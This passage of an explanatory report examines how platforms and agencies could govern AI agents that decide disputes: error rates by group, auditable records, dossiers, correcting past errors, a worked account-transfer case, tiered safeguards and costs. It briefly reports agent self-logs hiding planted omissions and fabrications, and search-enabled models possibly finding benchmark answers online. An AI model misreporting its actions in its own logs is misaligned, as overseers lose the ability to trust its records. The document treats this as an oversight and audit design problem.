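| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Max | 96% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 86% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 78% |

The search version of GPT-4o was much more consistent than ordinary GPT-4o but matched the vote less often, so consistency can't be used to measure accuracy. Matching the vote is an imperfect measure too, because losing bettors often say the vote itself was wrong. Some models may also have found the answer online, since they could search the web and the only safeguard was an instruction to ignore anything published after the decision.

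An agent can also do well on average while treating one group badly. The useful figure for accusations is the false-positive rate within each group, which is the share of its innocent members whom the agent finds at fault. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) measured this rate in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* for models that applied written policies on hate speech and unfair contract terms. Models with the policy pasted into their instructions had to guess at exceptions, such as a group's own use of a word that is otherwise an insult. Adding a short list of specific rules, with the exceptions checked first, lowered the false-positive rate for the affected groups by up to 24 percentage points.

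Comparing error rates between groups takes many cases. A deployer needs about 3,800 reviewed cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 3%. The deployer may also not know who belongs to which group. An easier first test is to rewrite a message in another dialect, or with mistakes a second-language speaker would make, and see whether the decision changes.

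### Records that an outsider can check

Suppose the platform tells the public that no recovery address changes while a dispute about it is open. An auditor can't check that claim as stated. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends that the platform settle four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the exact policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would decide the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching one of three possible verdicts.

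| Verdict | What the auditor might find for March |
| --- | --- |
| Contradicted | The account database shows an address that changed during an open dispute |
| Supported | The database captured every change, and none happened during an open dispute |
| Undecidable | The platform lost two days of dispute records, and some addresses changed on those days |

One clear exception can contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that nothing is missing. The agent's own log can't provide that evidence, because an action the agent never logged leaves no gap. Digital signatures don't help, since they only protect the entries that exist. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A method for detecting later edits revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software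 revealed all 28. A second record therefore has to come from a source other than the agent, such as the account database's list of changes.

In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm" for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that recipient and attachment. Under the firm's own policy, the missing permission contradicts its claim. Even a valid permission would not show what the person understood when they gave it. Zhao and colleagues invented the example for teaching and did not test the method.

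When a log has been lost, an auditor can usefully return a verdict of "undecidable" and report the loss as a separate failure. Treating the lost log as proof of a violation would assert something the auditor doesn't know, and treating it as proof of compliance would reward the deployer for losing logs. A dispute, however, has to end in a decision, so if the deployer is the claimant's opponent and has lost the record that would settle the matter, the decision should go against the deployer.

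For each decision, the deployer should keep the evidence exactly as the agent received it, the versions of the model and instructions, every tool call with its result, the findings, and the notices sent. These files will contain passports and private messages, so the deployer should limit who can see them and fix a date for deleting them. That date should fall far enough after the appeal deadline to leave time for finding faults in decisions that nobody appealed.

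### A dossier for the system, and a trigger for changes

Records of single decisions don't show how the deployer chose or tested the agent. Caputo proposes that US agencies add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record whenever they rely on an AI system for rules or decisions. It would describe what the system decides and what people still do, where its data came from, how accurate it is for different groups, how testers tried to break it, and who is responsible for it. It would also include a monitoring plan and a log of changes, and note any information the vendor refuses to disclose. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had followed an audit standard and an independent auditor had confirmed this. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw.

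The proposal would add paperwork to a system that Caputo himself describes as choked by it. He responds that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, but accepts that the proposal fails if audits become more expensive as fast as the systems become more complex. Nobody has tried it, so that remains an open question. The presumption also depends heavily on the auditors. If they check only that the documents exist, a court will be relying on documents whose contents the auditors haven't assessed.

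A dossier goes out of date when the model changes. Caputo would require an agency to update it, notify the public and explain the expected effects whenever a change is "material". A change could be material if the system approves a different share of claims, relies on different factors, treats some group differently, or has a new underlying design. The agency would set thresholds in advance so that routine adjustments don't trigger the process.

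Two models can approve the same share of claims and still decide many cases differently. Suppose a platform reruns 2,000 closed cases on a new model, and both the old and new models refuse 600. 80 people who won under the old model might lose under the new one, while 80 who lost might win. Badhe and Tiwari count changed decisions in this way, separating the errors that a new set of rules fixes from the correct decisions it makes wrong. The platform should also run the old model twice. If 60 cases change between those two runs, much of the 160-case difference between the models is randomness.

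Private deployers could adopt the dossier and the trigger voluntarily. A deployer that rents its model from a vendor should have a contract that requires the vendor to warn it of any update and lets it stay on the old version until it has finished this test.

### Correcting the other cases

When an appeal shows that the agent was wrong, the reviewer should ask whether the cause could have affected anyone else. The department behind Robodebt failed to do this when tribunals rejected income averaging. A deployer with good records can do better:

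1. Find the cause by rerunning the case with one thing changed at a time.
2. Stop the agent from deciding cases of that kind.
3. Search the records for past decisions that the same cause could have affected.
4. Have people decide those cases again, or a corrected agent whose results people check.
5. Correct the wrong ones and tell everyone affected, without waiting for them to appeal.

The deployer should search for affected cases by what the agent received, because the agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones. In the earlier example of an agent that misreads one kind of payslip, 3,000 of its 100,000 decisions were wrong. Searching for that kind of payslip might return 5,000 cases, which would take 1,000 hours to review at 12 minutes each. Reviewing all 100,000 would take 20,000 hours. To check that the search was wide enough, the deployer can review a random sample of the cases it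 left out.

Courts face a similar choice when they find an agency's system unlawful. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision the system made could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the flaw did not affect, and overwhelm the agency that has to decide their cases again. He thinks it is often better to leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects the flaw. But if the agency has systematically refused people who qualified, a court may have to set those refusals aside.

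Wrongful denials are easier to correct than wrongful grants, because the deployer can pay what it owes. Reversing a wrongful grant takes money back from a person who may have done nothing wrong and may have spent it. The reversal is a new decision against that person, who should get notice and a chance to answer before it takes effect. If the mistake was entirely the deployer's and the sum is small, it may be fairer to let the person keep the money.

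Account transfers are harder still, because correcting the decision for one user takes the account from another. If the platform discovers a year later that its agent had been ignoring signed agreements, the former partner has a strong claim to the shop's account. But the founder has run it since then, and may have gained new customers or sold the business. The platform should reopen the case and hear both again. It should also set a time limit in its terms, perhaps two years, after which it will compensate the loser of a wrong decision and leave the account where it is.

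## A full procedure for one account dispute

The founder of the shop Fern & Clay wrote to the platform on 6 March, four days after someone changed the account's recovery email. The table covers the dispute from that message to the end of an appeal. One agent talks to the founder and the former partner and collects their evidence. A second agent, which has no tools, decides the dispute from the file.

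| Date and step | What an agent may do alone | What it may not do | What software logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March: hold | Ask for a hold on the account | Impose a hold on an accusation alone | Who asked, proof of past access, the expiry date |
| 6 March: notice | Describe the founder's allegation | Choose who receives the message | Each address, and whether the message arrived |
| 7 March: evidence | Fetch the log, and ask both sides for documents by 14 March | Tell either side who is ahead | Every request, and the original files |
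| 12 March: read-back | Summarise each side's case and accept corrections | Drop a point that the person wants kept | The summary before and after |
| 15 March: provisional finding | Find that the founder agreed, that they did not, or that the evidence doesn't settle it | Find fraud, or use anything that only one side has seen | The model version, the instructions, and the findings with quoted passages |
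| 15 March: reasons | Nothing, because software builds the notice from the findings and the terms | Reword the notice | The notice as sent |
| 18 March: action gate | Request the change by case number | Supply an email address | Each check, and the account database's own record |
| By 14 April: appeal | Sort the file for the reviewer | Reject or close the appeal | The reviewer's first view, final decision and documents opened |
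| After the appeal: correction | Search for cases with the same cause | Reverse any of them | The cause, and the cases found |

Software grants the hold if the account's history shows that the founder once had access. The hold blocks changes that are hard to undo, but customers can still buy. It should also pause the platform's own deadlines. In Which?'s *Why scammers want access to your social media account*, Oliver, whose account was hijacked, says that Meta started a countdown to delete it permanently while he was trying to get it back.

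The first notice goes to the old address, the new one and any other contact on file. NIST similarly requires US federal services, after an account recovery, to notify every email address and phone number registered for notifications and explain what to do if the recipient didn't request the recovery. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web authentication, calls a delay with notice to the account holder "essential for mitigating illegitimate access".

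The deciding agent runs twice, with the order of the parties swapped. Its finding stays provisional for three days after the notice, so that either side can point out an obvious mistake, such as the platform overlooking a document it received. On 18 March the action gate checks that the notice arrived, the deadlines have passed, the two runs agreed and no message from either side is unread.

### When the records are clear

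Suppose the partner uploads a signed agreement on 8 March. The platform shows it to the founder, who replies on 10 March that the signature is real but that the partner never paid the agreed price. Neither has anything to add at the read-back, so the platform can decide on 12 March without waiting for the deadline.

In both runs, the agent finds that the founder agreed to the transfer, so the new address stays on the account. The founder learns from the notice that the platform decides only who controls the account, and that a court can deal with the unpaid money.

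The founder appeals on 15 March and argues that without payment there was no transfer. The reviewer reads the agreement itself because a summary could easily lose the difference between "on signing" and "on payment", which would lead to opposite results. The agreement's wording is "on signing", so the reviewer upholds the decision on 17 March and the hold ends, 11 days after the founder's first message.

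### When the records settle nothing

Suppose no agreement arrives by 14 March. The founder says there never was one, and the partner says they both signed it. According to the log, someone changed the address from the shop's laptop, which both of them used.

Both runs return "undetermined". The agent has already named the document that could settle the question and given the partner a date for sending it, so it has no reason to keep the case open. It applies the burden of proof, which falls on the partner because the partner relies on the disputed change. The partner hasn't shown that the founder agreed to that change, so the founder's address is restored and the partner receives the notice quoted earlier. If the two runs had disagreed, a person would have decided instead.

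At noon on 18 March the gate restores the old address, allows one password reset through it and logs the partner out everywhere. The rest of the hold stays in place until the appeal period ends. The founder can withdraw the shop's takings, but only to the bank account that was on file before 2 March, and the software records the amounts in case the partner wins later.

The partner finds the agreement on 20 March and appeals. The reviewer reads the original file, writes down a first view and shows the agreement to the founder, who says the signature is forged. An agent could do little with that reply except weigh the founder's word against the partner's. The reviewer asks the partner how the document reached them, and the partner forwards the email it came in, sent from the founder's address on 20 February. The founder's email provider had digitally signed the message, and that digital signature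 is valid.

On 27 March the reviewer reverses the decision. Both sides again get three days to point out a mistake, and the partner's address returns on 30 March. The reviewer doesn't add a finding that the founder lied, because that finding would need its own notice. Without the email, the reviewer would have had only a contested signature and two contradictory stories, and the founder would have kept the account.

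The agent didn't misread anything here, so the platform can let it keep deciding similar cases. But the reviewer records that a late document changed the result. If many appeals succeed for that reason, a week is too short and the platform should allow two.

### A standard in three tiers

Most disputes don't need the full procedure. In the table, (L) marks what a law or binding government rule already requires somewhere, for some disputes, and (P) marks a proposal.

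| Tier | Notice | Evidence | Interim measure | Who decides | Appeal | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and reversible | How to object (L), with a short reason (P) | The deployer's records and what the claimant sends (P) | None (P) | The agent (P) | A different model, then a person on request (P) | A random sample of decisions (P) |
| Serious but reversible | A warning to everyone affected (P), and specific reasons afterwards (L) | Each side sees and answers the other's (P) | Provisional credit (L), or a hold that expires (P) | The agent, behind an action gate (P) | A person who can reverse the decision (L) | Tests before launch and monitoring (L), with separate error rates for grants and denials (P) |
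| Serious and hard to reverse, or an accusation of fraud | The grounds, before anyone loses anything (L) | A chance to question witnesses (L), and evidence of intent for fraud (P) | Payments continue (L), or a hold until the appeal ends (P) | A person (L) | A second person (P), then an outside body (L) | The same, plus planted errors to test the reviewers (P) |

No single law requires a whole row of safeguards. Information on how to object and the human decision come from Canada's directive, and the top tier's notice, witnesses and continued payments come from *Goldberg*. Provisional credit comes from Regulation E, reasons from the EU's Digital Services Act, human intervention from the GDPR, testing from the OMB memorandum, and automatic outside review from Medicare Advantage. A law can also require more than the tier does. For example, Regulation E provides for provisional credit even on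 a disputed $20 debit.

The hold keeps the shop's dispute in the middle tier, because the platform can still return the account intact. If the platform wanted to ban the partner for fraud, the case would move to the top tier and an agent could no longer decide it. In every tier, anyone who stands to lose something they already have should be told beforehand and have a chance to respond before it is taken.

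### Rescuing a hijacked account

In the second version of the dispute, the founder waited 12 days for the old address to come back. If a stranger had stolen the account, that would be far too long.

The hold takes only minutes, though, and limits what a thief can do. The platform can also restore an account on the same day if the claimant passes two independent recovery checks set up before the dispute and the present holder's devices first appeared on the day of the change. The former partner's phone has been logged in for two years, so the partner would still be heard first. A drawback of this rule is that a thief who had been in the account for months would also get the slower procedure.

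Owners can also wait a long time without such a procedure. *Amazon locked my account after a hacker stole my gift cards* (Elliott, 2026) describes the case of Joanne Crissey, whom Amazon emailed twice to say that her phone number and email address had changed. She called almost daily for over a month. Amazon changed the email address back but not the phone number, so she still couldn't log in, and its staff kept promising a solution within 24 to 48 hours. She got her account back only after Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted the company. One case can't show how long owners usually wait, but no hearing caused this delay. It seems that nobody handling her case had both the file and the authority to fix it.

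A legal deadline can make a large system resolve claims quickly. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters tricked into sending money, usually within five business days. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, the banks resolved 84% of claims within that time during the first nine months, and 97% within 35 days. Those claims are easier than the shop's in one way, because the banks pay and no other customer loses anything.

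### What fraudsters learn from published rules

If the platform publishes its rules, a dishonest claimant will know that a signed agreement wins and can forge one. The UK scheme gives some evidence on how often people abuse a published right to money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that banks rejected 0.2% of claims, worth 0.5% of the money claimed, because the customer had invented the scam. A few banks suspected more invented scams but couldn't prove them. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) also saw no sign that customers had become significantly less careful.

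This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed. Abuse may grow as more people learn about it.

Professional fraudsters do seem to have responded to the scheme. It doesn't cover payments abroad, and losses from international scams of this kind rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics could not say how much of the rise the scheme had caused, but most of the people it interviewed thought fraudsters were changing their methods. A platform that guards email changes should therefore expect more attacks on phone numbers and through whichever support channel has the fewest checks.

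Keeping the rules secret wouldn't prevent this, because criminals can learn a support system's weaknesses by trying it repeatedly, while an owner may deal with it only once. *Achievement Unlocked* (2026), a study of crime against video game players, found that some attackers moved stolen accounts to regions where the company offered little support. In at least two cases, attackers posed as the victim and persuaded support staff to change the account's details. The study also found that victims on some platforms could not report a theft because they had to log in to open a ticket.

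So the platform should publish what each side has to prove, what evidence counts and when the deadlines fall. It can keep its fraud detector's signals and thresholds secret, since a score can't decide the case. It also shouldn't treat a history of disputes as a sign of dishonesty, because someone who reports a second hijacking may be a repeat victim. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026), 18% of victims with a single incident had suffered an account takeover, compared with 80% of those with four or more.

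Parties may also use AI to fit their story to the published rules. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) reports results from eBay, where an AI system wrote the defence in some payment disputes. The defence won 45.7% of 659 disputes with the system and 34.6% of 1,548 without it.

Most of that gap probably comes from the mix of cases. Fraud disputes, which the defence wins about half the time, made up 76% of the AI group but 46% of the other. If both groups had the same mix of fraud disputes and complaints about missing parcels, the gap would have been about 3 percentage points instead of 11. Even those 3 points may not be due to the AI, because the cases weren't assigned at random.

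### What it costs a small deployer

Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer service case by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. If collecting the evidence and the two deciding runs cost $3 each, testing the stated reasons costs $2, and one dispute in three leads to an appeal that takes an hour of a $75-an-hour reviewer's time, the average cost is $9 + $2 + $25 = $36 per dispute. On a $4,000 account, the procedure recovers its cost if it lowers the chance of a wrongful transfer by at least 0.9 percentage points. Because the procedure costs more than a $20 refund, the lowest tier leaves most of it out.

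The UK scheme suggests costs of a similar size. Frontier Economics estimated the banks' extra costs, excluding reimbursements, at £44 million to £56 million a year. Fraud prevention accounted for £31 million to £42 million of this, leaving about £13 million to £14 million for handling claims, disputes and reporting. Banks closed about 58,400 reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the handling costs are very roughly £55 to £60 a claim.

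The scheme's overall value for money is less clear. Scam losses fell by £73 million a year, more than the extra costs. But if the scheme caused the entire rise in international scams, the net benefit falls to between −£4 million and £8 million, even after allowing for scams not yet reported. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, objected that counting scams by payment date gives incomplete figures, because victims of investment and romance scams may take a long time to realise what happened.

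For a small deployer, the main problem is fixed costs. Reviewing 3,000 decisions to measure an error rate takes about 600 hours, which is too much for a firm with 40 disputes a year. Such a firm can use an agent only to collect the documents and have an employee decide the disputes, which takes 40 hours a year at an hour each. If it wants an agent to decide, it can buy one from a vendor that has tested it across many customers and will show the results. Sharing the expense this way is already common among UK payment firms, and 12 of 23 told Frontier Economics that they used outside providers against these scams. A deployer that can't pay for either the tests or the employee doesn't have the money to automate the decision safely.

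### A fast agent or a slow queue

An agent that answers at once but makes some mistakes could do less harm than a careful procedure that leaves everyone waiting. Queues for human review can be very bad. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2026 Trends in Identity Report Webinar*, no identity crime victims with three or more kinds of financial harm reported a resolution.

Suppose that the procedure prevents the same expected loss as in the earlier invented figures, $160 on a $4,000 account. If the owner is locked out for 12 days and loses $50 a day, the wait costs $600, so the fast agent is better. If the hold lets the shop keep trading and the owner loses only $10 a day, the same wait costs $120, so the procedure is better. The two are equal at about $13 a day.

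A platform that can reliably return wrongly transferred accounts has even less reason to wait. The procedure would then prevent an expected loss of only $34, while even a two-day wait at $50 a day would cost $100. On those figures, hearing the former partner first doesn't save money, so the case for it rests on respect for the partner.

The objection is therefore right about some disputes, and the best response is to shorten the wait. Nearly all of the 12 days were set aside for the founder and the partner to reply, while the agents' work took minutes. When an owner is locked out, a platform can give the other side two days to answer instead of seven, decide as soon as both sides have finished, and have people handle only appeals and cases where the runs disagree.

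The procedure also has to measure speed from the first complaint to the remedy. SmarterArticles reports that Jasmine Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal to Meta, which then closed her appeal within minutes. A system that measured only its response time would have recorded her case as a success.
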